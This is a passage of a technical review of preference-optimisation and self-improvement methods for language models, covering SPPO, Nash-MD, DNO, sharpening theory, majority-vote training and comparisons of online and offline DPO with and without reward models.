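$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

where η/2 stands in for the logarithm of *Z_t*. In the example the true value is 1.51 and the approximation is 1.5. The target for A is 0, so its probability should stay the same, and the targets for B and C are −0.35 and 0.35. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, and it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. SPPO gives each answer its own target, which discourages this.

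Convergence is more of a problem. The new policy in the table beats the old one 50.8% of the time but is slightly further from the equilibrium, with a KL divergence of 0.52 instead of 0.51. In this cycle the exact update never brings the policy closer, so the policy keeps circling. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers the average of the policies from all *T* rounds, whose remaining disadvantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. Using that average would mean storing every policy and picking one at random for each answer. Developers normally keep one policy, usually the last or the best on a validation set, which the theorem doesn't cover.

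Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to fix this. Before each update, it mixes the current policy with the reference model. The update then starts from this mixture and uses it as the opponent. With a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third and a mixing weight of 0.1, the example policy moves to 76% A, 8% B and 16% C, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.51 to 0.43. They proved that the last policy converges at a rate proportional to 1/*T*. However, the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every answer, and the policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, which pulls that equilibrium towards the reference model.

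### Direct Nash Optimization and its trial

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aims at the same update but fits it using pairs of answers. DNO first computes each answer's win rate against the current policy. For two answers whose win rates differ by *d*, it sets a target probability of σ(*d*) and trains the policy so that the difference between the two answers' log ratios, log(π_θ/π_t), divided by η, predicts that target. In the example, the win rates of C and B differ by 0.233, so the target is 56%. Taking differences cancels *Z_t*, as it does in the derivation of DPO.

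Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler version. Exact win rates are unavailable, so it keeps only pairs in which one answer is clearly better and sets that answer's target win rate to 100%. The loss is then the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference model. They describe the result as a carefully designed iterative DPO.

Training started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, split into three parts, one for each round. For every prompt, the policy generated five answers and GPT-4-Turbo, the "teacher", generated a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scored all six on a 6-point scale. A preferred answer needed at least 5 points, and the dispreferred answer had to score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the preferred answer came from the policy.

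The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| DNO using only pairs the teacher won, three rounds | 19.2% | 21.6% |
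| DNO, three rounds | 25.0% | 22.6% |

Sampling new answers and actually comparing them both seem to have helped. SPIN, which always labels the teacher's answer as better, did worst of the trained models. Rosset and colleagues stress the value of letting the policy's own answers beat the teacher's. Controlling for length cuts the advantage of doing so from 5.8 points to 1.0. The average answer had grown from 1,174 characters to 2,228.

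The paper's headline win rate of 33% comes from a separate six-round run with about ten times as many prompts. In that run, the length-controlled win rate fell to 9.0% after the first round, below the starting model's, and then rose to 33.1%. The run's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 6.88 to 7.42 after two rounds, then fell to 6.97 by the end. In the three-round run, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six academic tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

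These 2024 results are for a small model and depend heavily on GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the teacher answers, labelled the pairs, judged the benchmark and supplied the answers to beat. The trial also can't show whether DNO handles cyclic preferences, because each of the six answers was given a score out of 6, and comparisons based on such scores cannot form a cycle.

### Did handling cycles produce the gains?

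SPPO offers a better comparison of losses, because Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the same prompts and the same labeller, changing only the loss. Over three rounds, SPPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5%. Iterative DPO reached 23.8% and 24.2%, then dropped to 22.3%. The labeller, PairRM, compares two answers at a time, so in principle it can represent cyclic preferences.

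But the improvement could come from SPPO's separate targets for each answer, which would help even when a single score can represent the preferences. One of the paper's own checks gives some support to this explanation. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from two answers instead of five, the final result was almost the same, at 28.3%. The method averages over several opponents to detect that an answer beats some rivals and loses to others, so the result would probably have dropped more if cycles had mattered much.

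The benchmark is also a poor test of the theory, because every model faces the same opponent. Against a fixed opponent, each answer has a fixed probability of winning, which works as an ordinary score. In the cycle, if the opponent always answers A, the best policy always answers C and wins 67% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. A high win rate against GPT-4-Turbo is therefore little evidence that a policy is near an equilibrium.

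Munos and colleagues compared trained policies with one another on summarising Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Against the same baseline, pure self-play won 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained to beat the fixed starting model won 14.8%. They caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two pipelines used different learned models, which may differ in quality.

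Later work has tried to make these methods more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies self-play for policies with shared parameters, a more realistic setting than a table of answers. It proves that the last policy converges but finds a possible instability, and proposes a stabilised version called Nash Prox. *S-SPPO* (2026) addresses SPPO's uncalibrated preference margins by adjusting them according to how similar in meaning the two answers are. SRPO, which trains a model to revise its answers, also avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption in its derivation.

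### Where the comparisons come from

All of these methods need a preference oracle, which is anything that can compare two new answers and return a winner or a probability of winning. They don't give each answer a fixed score, but they query the oracle about the policy's new answers in every round.

| Method | Oracle in the language-model experiments | Second network trained on preferences? |
|---|---|---|
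| Nash-MD | Pairwise preference model | Yes |
| SPPO | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | Yes |
| DNO | GPT-4-Turbo with a grading prompt | No, but an outside judge |

PairRM was trained on human preference datasets and rates the policy's answers throughout training. Using it therefore still requires a separate reward model, and Wu and colleagues call it a small reward model. Unlike the usual kind, it takes two answers at once as input. *S-SPPO* describes the same arrangement, with an off-the-shelf reward model labelling the pairs. Swamy, Dann and colleagues call their approach free of reward models, meaning that it doesn't assume a score exists; they allow the oracle to be a trained preference model, a person or a prompted language model.

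DNO doesn't train a separate reward model, and it fits the broad definition of self-improvement that Yang and colleagues use. But its new information comes from a much stronger model, which provides both judgments and example answers.

A policy could in principle act as its own oracle, since the update only needs win rates. But the convergence proofs would no longer apply directly, because they assume fixed preferences. When a policy judges itself, its preferences can change with every update, and this can change the equilibrium too.

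## Theory: what a model can gain from its own judgments

A language model trained only on its own judgments receives no new information, and by the data-processing argument it cannot create any. It can still improve, because it may contain what it needs for a good answer but rarely produce one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats self-improvement as a computational problem, in which training reduces the computation needed to extract knowledge already in the weights.

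### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues start from a self-reward, which is any score that the model alone gives to an answer. It could be the probability the model assigns to the answer, or a grade the model writes when prompted. Sharpening trains the model to put more probability on answers with a high self-reward. A perfectly sharpened model always gives the answer that the original model scored highest.

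Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer. This reward can help because a model that writes one token at a time can easily miss its own most likely answer. Suppose it opens with "Since" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "Since" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "Let" it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with "Since" and ends with a 6% answer.

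Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Sharpening uses this difference. It trains the model to give that answer more probability, and once the probability is above 50%, greedy decoding always finds the answer.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on it. Another is to put the self-reward into the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. The closed form behind DPO then becomes

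$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and the only wrong answer has 0.40, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the correct answer rises to 0.69. Repeating the step from each new policy raises it to 0.84 and then 0.96, without a label. But sharpening amplifies whichever answer the model already favours, so if the wrong answer starts at 0.60, the same steps take the correct one from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04.

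### How often the best answer has to appear

Training a model on its own samples can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which is 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over prompts. If that probability is 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that, for a method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to this coefficient.

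Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this limit if the network can represent the distribution of those selected answers. A version based on DPO needs only two answers per prompt, but its guarantee requires more assumptions, including a minimum gap between the most likely answer and the runner-up. Adding deliberate exploration of unusual answers can remove the dependence on coverage, but only when the set of possible policies has a simple enough structure.

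Huang and colleagues also tested whether likely answers tend to be good ones, using seven models and six sets of maths, logic and science questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat taking a single random sample in every pairing of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some pairings more samples made the results worse. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to reliably indicate which answers were good. In other cases the method chose short answers that left out useful reasoning, because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability.

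Fine-tuning on the selected answers made some of the improvement permanent. It raised Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, by 19% relative to the original model's greedy decoding. The gain was 12% on a set of logic questions but only 2% on GSM8K, which has easier maths problems. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues trained only on pairings of model and dataset where selection already looked promising, and they report the best checkpoint from each run.

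### What a majority vote rewards

The probability of a whole answer can also be misleading when many derivations lead to the same result. Suppose a model reaches the correct result through six different derivations, each with a probability of 10%, and a wrong result through one derivation with a probability of 40%. Squaring and renormalizing these probabilities reduces the correct result's share from 60% to 27%. A majority vote avoids this by counting only final results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, majority voting generally gave larger gains than selecting answers by raw probability.

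In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) analyzed training on such votes, with a reward of 1 for the most frequent answer among the policy's samples and 0 for every other answer. They proved that the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof assumes a separate parameter for each answer, a small KL penalty and very small updates. For example, if a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and a correct one has 40%, the wrong answer wins a vote among five samples 68% of the time. Most updates therefore reinforce it, and it wins later votes more often.

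Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and has a 60% chance of being right on 70 of them and a 40% chance on the other 30. Its expected accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 70%, even though it falls from 40% to zero on the 30 questions. Such training can't raise accuracy above the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was already correct.

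A real network may not even reach that ceiling, because it uses the same weights for every question and can learn shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could win every vote by answering "0" to every maths problem.

One proposed reward uses the steps of a derivation as well as its final answer. It checks which of the sampled final answers has the highest probability under the model after each step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the response's own final answer was the most likely one after an average of 82% of the steps in correct responses, compared with 24% in incorrect responses. A model's probabilities can therefore contain evidence of correctness that a vote on final answers misses. However, the proof that this reward improves the policy assumes that it already ranks a suitable answer highest and seldom misclassifies incorrect derivations. Training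 time can also grow in inverse proportion to that answer's starting probability, so this method also depends on coverage.

### Guarantees for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) extends the theory from one round of training to many. In each round, the current policy samples two answers to each prompt, and the self-reward for each answer is again its log-probability. A loss similar to DPO's trains the next policy to match the difference between the two rewards, with the current policy as the reference model. If β is 1 and there is no sampling error, this procedure is the repeated squaring described above.

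They describe the starting model by its condition number, κ₀, which is the same as the coverage coefficient. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a high κ₀. They proved that, for a single round with *n* samples, there are hard cases in which every self-rewarding method falls short. In these cases, the new policy gives its own top answer at most half the time on a share of prompts that is at least of order √(κ₀/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the policy class.

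Their main theorem covers *T* rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of samples in each round, and *c* is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem requires *c* and γ to be positive and β to shrink as *n* grows. It also assumes that the network can represent the best policy for the training objective.

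The bound falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The starting model's κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model.

The definition of *c* undermines this conclusion. Because *c* also covers the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/*c*, so the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Suppose the starting model gives its top answer a probability of 1% on every prompt, *c* is 0.01 and *n* is 10,000. The expression in brackets is 20 after one round and 13 after two, and it never falls below 10. A less confident starting model makes *c* smaller, which raises the bound however long training continues. The theorem also assumes that the policy's confidence stays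 above *c* in every later round, although stability is part of what the theorem is meant to explain.

Even where the bound is small, it guarantees only that the policy is confident, not that its top answer is correct. A policy that always answered "0" with near certainty would satisfy the bound.

### Why written judgments need a separate analysis

Fu and colleagues set out to explain the kind of self-rewarding training that Yuan and colleagues introduced, in which the policy reads an answer and writes a grade. Their theorems do not cover this procedure because the theorems define the reward as the policy's log-probability. Huang and colleagues use a general definition of sharpening that includes written grades, but their training guarantees also use log-probability, and they ran no experiments in which a model writes grades.

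A log-probability reward always ranks answers in the same order as the policy, but a written grade can reverse that order. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% but receives a grade one point higher than the wrong answer, the closed form with β at 1 raises its probability to 64%. Written grades could correct errors that sharpening by probability would reinforce. They could also introduce errors where the policy's most probable answer was right, so whether they help depends on how accurately the model grades.

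### Measuring what a model can recognise

Song and colleagues measured this directly through the generation-verification gap, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers that a model accepts. They sampled 128 answers to each prompt and had a model judge each answer once. They used models that had only been pre-trained, so that later training would not confound the results. Answers were judged by the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct", by a score that followed written reasoning, or by pairwise comparison in a knockout tournament.

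They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is 10 of the 60 points available, or 17%. On maths problems, this relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute when the model wrote out its reasoning before scoring. With nearly every method, some small models had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems.

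Scale did not help on every task, as the results for two Qwen-2 models show.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| 4×4 sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4×4 sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Recognising a fact probably requires the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model has little to gain from judging its own answers to trivia questions. Checking a sudoku should be much easier than solving one, but only the largest models benefited from judging their own sudoku solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw examples of checking maths during pre-training but few of checking sudokus, so smaller models lacked the reasoning to check them.

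The gap also shrinks with training. On GSM8K with written judgments, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the 7-billion-parameter model used the probability of "Correct" as its judgment instead, the gap almost disappeared after one round.

Answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues found that the chance of at least one of *k* samples being correct rose over the rounds for small *k* but fell for large *k*. The 100-question example has the same pattern. On each of the 30 questions where the model favoured the wrong answer, the chance that ten samples include a correct one falls from 99% before training to zero afterwards.

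The gap also depends on how the model judges answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gap was 5.3 points when answers were judged by the probability of "Correct", 2.8 when the model wrote out scores, and 7.7 when answers had to pass both tests. When a different model was the judge, the gap grew with the judge's pre-training compute and shrank with that of the model producing the answers. An outside judge therefore helps most when it is strong relative to the model producing the answers, and a weaker one may not help at all.

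If training reproduces the distribution of accepted answers exactly, accuracy in that round rises by the size of the gap. In the experiments, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more than this in the first round, but only because they learned to put their answers in the required format. Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that learning to solve easy problems reliably also helps a model with harder ones, though they did not observe this.

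## Experiments that compare training with and without a reward model

Pipelines with a reward model usually do better in experiments than training a policy directly on preference pairs, although in theory the two can give the same result. Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the methods also differ in their training data. The method without a reward model is typically offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, while the pipeline with a reward model trains on new answers from the current policy.

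### Four combinations

Swamy and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled version of this comparison. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on four datasets.

Other studies use new answers but no trained reward model. Guo and colleagues had an outside language model pick the better of two answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, checked final answers against known solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, relied on signs that users were dissatisfied with a reply. The remaining combination uses a reward model to label only a fixed set of answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* tests this with a method called DP3O.

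| Answers used in training | No separate reward model | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Offline DPO | DP3O |
| New answers from the policy | Guo and colleagues; Pang and colleagues; DRIFT (preferred answers only) | Swamy and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; most iterative DPO |

Comparing two methods in the same row shows the effect of the reward model, and comparing two in the same column shows the effect of new answers. The usual comparison is between offline DPO at the top left and the full pipeline at the bottom right, which differ in both respects.

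### One dataset, one checkpoint, one optimiser

Swamy and colleagues tried to compare training with and without a reward model while keeping everything else the same. They used Pythia models (an open family) with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries. They then used about 93,000 human preference pairs to train a policy directly with offline DPO and, separately, to train a reward model, starting each from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

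In the online version, the policy writes 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranks them. The top and bottom summaries become a new preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs with the same settings as before. There is only one round, because the policy writes all its summaries before training starts. Both versions use DPO, so any difference between them can't come from a better algorithm, such as PPO. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

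Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate across the amounts of preference data they tested. Extra training doesn't explain this lead, because both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of gradient steps. They had also tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored well above the figures in earlier papers.

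They then took a policy already trained with offline DPO and gave it a round of online DPO. This improved the policy more than a second pass of offline DPO over the original pairs did. The reward model in the online round was trained on the same human judgments as the policy, so it supplied something from those judgments that the policy had failed to learn. The online round also improved the policy on a measure that combined the policy's fit to the preference data with its KL divergence from the reference model, and this measure didn't involve GPT-4o.

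### Explanations that fit poorly

One possible explanation is that more examples make learning easier, even if they add no information. To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the policy also summarise the posts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of training examples. The win rate barely changed. This is evidence that the benefit doesn't keep growing with the number of examples, though the original 93,000 posts may already have provided most of it.

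Another explanation for the gap is that offline DPO does a poor job of keeping the policy close to the reference model. But in earlier work, adding a KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers didn't fully close the gap. SimPO also does well on several benchmarks without any reference model.

Another possible explanation is that reward models learn from varied data better than policies do. The human preference pairs contained summaries from many policies. To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o picked the better one. They trained both the policy and the reward model on these pairs. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had trained, which they take as evidence against this explanation.

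In the same experiment, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model. Both methods trained on that model's own summaries and differed mainly in the source of the labels. Offline DPO used labels from GPT-4o, while online DPO used labels from a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices. The reward model therefore had no clear advantage in the first round once direct training used on-policy data. This suggests that at least part of the original gap came from training on other models' summaries.

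The gain in the next round is consistent with this. By then offline DPO had changed the policy, and only the online version got labels for the new summaries. The researchers did not have GPT-4o label those summaries, so the experiment can't show whether fresh labels made without a reward model would have worked equally well.

### How accurate implicit rewards are

Reward models may help because they predict preferences more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs: an ordinary reward model, a model that scored a summary by summing its tokens' log-probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least.

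This ranking also held when the scorers chose among new summaries. A policy wrote several summaries of each post, and GPT-4o judged the one each scorer rated highest. As the number of candidates grew, the scorers' ranking came to match their ranking on the held-out pairs exactly. Even DPO's implicit reward could pick out better summaries from the DPO policy's own samples, which is some evidence that a policy can improve using its own scores. However, the separate reward model still chose significantly better summaries.

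*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports the same pattern on a dataset of conversations. A reward model based on Mistral-7B provided the "true" preferences, so the researchers could check predicted probabilities as well as choices. They trained both kinds of scorer from the same Pythia checkpoints (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) with the same optimiser. The separate reward model trained from Pythia predicted probabilities closer to the true ones. It was also more accurate at finding the best and worst answers in sets of new answers, at every set size tested from 2 to 16.

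The output layer may be part of the reason. A reward model turns the network's final features into one number, while a policy turns them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. With 2,000 features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the reward model's output layer has 2,000 weights and the policy's has 100 million. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels completely, but the reward model stayed at chance. Because the reward model can't memorise noise, it may have to learn more general patterns.

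*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the weakness of implicit rewards. Its theory also covers language models that judge an answer by replying "Yes" or "No". This matters because a loop without a separate reward model can get its labels from written judgments as well as from DPO's implicit reward, and a prompted judge isn't necessarily as inaccurate as the implicit reward.

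### The simple-scorer explanation

Better accuracy does not explain why one network learns the preferences better than another with nearly the same architecture. Swamy and colleagues argue from their theory that this happens because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that two-stage training therefore needs less data than offline training.

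Their best direct evidence that summaries are easy to judge comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was not noticeably better. They then looked for tasks where their explanation predicts that online DPO has no advantage.

In one test, the policy had to summarise each post in two words, so writing a summary involved very few choices. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the summaries in the training data. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO with a reward model raised the win rate by at most about one point.

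Another test measured quality with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. A perfect scorer would need the text of that summary, and a policy that had the text could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO produced no improvement. Another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

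Both results fit the explanation but could have other causes. The two-word summaries were limited to five tokens, and the policy sampled at a low temperature, which reduces variety. Many of its 25 summaries may therefore have been identical, leaving the reward model little to choose from. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the human-written summary, so it probably scored new summaries inaccurately. An inaccurate reward model wouldn't be expected to help under almost any explanation.

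The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear once there is enough preference data to determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments. They infer that summarisation would need far more data than they had, which is possible but untested. They also did not measure the complexity of the learned functions. They claim only that, of the explanations they considered, this one has the least evidence against it.

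### The case for the policy's own answers

Tang and colleagues give more importance to where the answers come from. They compared offline and online training, both using the IPO loss, which moves the difference between two answers' log ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. The offline version used stored answers, while the online version sampled answers from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same stored pairs.

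The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because one training run may change a policy much more than another. A separate "golden" preference model judged each policy's answers against those of a fixed opponent. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Better tuning of the online version is unlikely to explain its advantage, because the researchers used only one set of settings for it but searched over many for the offline version.

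The researchers then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the stored data's narrower coverage nor its lower-quality answers explained it convincingly, and it remained when they changed the type of loss or enlarged the policy. Offline training did improve when the stored answers were close to what the starting policy would write. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' experiment using GPT-4o's labels, where the reward model's first-round advantage disappeared.

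Tang and colleagues also found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers people preferred, but wrote worse answers. The two abilities showed little correlation. This can happen if, for example, training raises the probability of a preferred answer from one in a billion to one in 100 million. The answer's log ratio rises by 2.3, which can be enough to rank the pair correctly, but the policy will still almost never write that answer.

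This finding is compatible with the one about implicit rewards. Swamy and colleagues measured how well a scorer chooses among answers that a policy has already written, while Tang and colleagues measured whether a policy that ranks answers well also writes good ones. A more accurate scorer can help with labelling even if training the policy to classify better barely improves its writing.

The two groups still disagree about the value of on-policy data. Swamy and colleagues' data-processing argument implies that a reward model's labels on new answers add no new human preferences. The new answers can still direct training towards choices the policy makes, but this helps only if their labels are accurate. On this reading, the reward model and the new answers are useful together, and the diagonal comparison measures their combined effect.

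### A reward model without new answers

DP3O tests how much a reward model can contribute when the policy trains only on stored answers. It first fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then uses the model's predictions to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred answer as certain to win. DP3O trains towards a target probability of

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and α controls how much weight the original label keeps. If the reward model gives that choice a 60% chance and α is 0.5, the target is 80%. The policy can reach this target with a finite gap between the two implicit rewards, unlike DPO's usual target of 100%.

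The experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each win rate in the table below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset. For the last two columns, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs.

| Method | Training time | Original labels | 30% swapped | 45% swapped |
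|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.9 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.6 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.7 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO while saving about 42% of the training time. With the original labels, however, DP3O closes only half the gap between offline and iterative DPO in win rate, and about a third of the gap in average true reward. The reward model's judgments therefore seem to help even without new answers, but new answers add more.

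The policy did worse when the soft labels came from an implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. This is one of the few tests here that changes the scorer but keeps the answers the same. The result suggests that the benefit of soft labels doesn't come merely from making the labels less certain.

The results with swapped labels show the risk of depending on a reward model. With 45% of the labels swapped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, and the final policy won only 17% of comparisons with the starting model. Each round turned the reward model's bad judgments into confident new labels. DP3O was less vulnerable because an uncertain reward model gives probabilities near 50%, which change the policy only slightly.

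### Outside judges in place of a trained scorer

A loop can also train on new answers using an outside judge instead of a separate reward model, as Guo and colleagues' online DPO does. In Rosset and colleagues' trial of Direct Nash Optimization, such a loop beat offline DPO, though its labels came from a much stronger model.

An outside judge can require a lot of compute. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, using up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers trained Haiku directly on Opus's scores to estimate the best achievable performance, but they considered this impractical for ordinary training. Their own methods used Haiku for most of the grading and consulted Opus less often. Training a reward model on a limited number of the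 outside judge's scores is another way to use that judge less.

### Checked answers

Some tasks have answers that are easy to check reliably. Pang and colleagues used GSM8K, whose training set has about 7,500 maths problems with known answers. In each round, the policy, starting with Llama-2-70B-chat, wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one. The researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, trained the policy on up to 60,000 pairs, and used the new policy for the next round.

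They added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here *y_w* is the correct solution, |*y_w*| is its length in tokens, and α sets the weight of the new term. In these experiments, standard DPO made correct solutions less likely during training, which its loss allows. The new term directly rewards the policy for making them more likely.

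| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% |
| Standard DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions | 63.5% |
| With the extra term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 1 with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Comparing round 2 with the version of round 1 that had twice as many pairs isolates the value of fresh answers better than most comparisons do. Both used the same problems, checker and loss, and neither used a reward model. Letting the improved policy write new solutions raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while doubling the number of pairs from the original policy raised it by 1.7. Replacing the loss with standard DPO on round 1's pairs lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, more than all the later rounds together added.

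The known answers seem to have helped the policy more than its own majority votes could have. The starting model was 70.7% accurate when the most common of its 32 sampled answers was used. After four rounds, the trained policy reached 81.6% with a single answer and 88.7% with voting. The method also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on the harder maths problems in MATH, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

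The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. Pang and colleagues suggest that reusing the same problems limits learning. Each preference pair also needs an incorrect solution, which a better policy produces less often, so they sampled more randomly in the last two rounds to get enough mistakes. Besides providing a way to check answers, the dataset supplied human-written solutions, which the researchers included among the correct ones so that problems the policy couldn't solve would still have a preferred solution.

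These results show that a language model can improve over several rounds of training without a separate reward model when its answers can be checked reliably. They provide less evidence about tasks like writing a polite reply, which have no known answer to compare with.

### Signs that users are dissatisfied

For open-ended conversation, DRIFT takes its signal from users' reactions. Few users rate answers, but many complain or ask for corrections when a reply is unhelpful. In WildFeedback, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4 labelled about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

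DRIFT begins with a round of training on 491 pairs in which a user was first dissatisfied with a reply and then satisfied with a revised one. In each later round, a reply that dissatisfied a user serves as the dispreferred answer, and the current policy writes the preferred answer after reading the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. The policy is then trained on the pair with DPO, without any check that the new answer is better.

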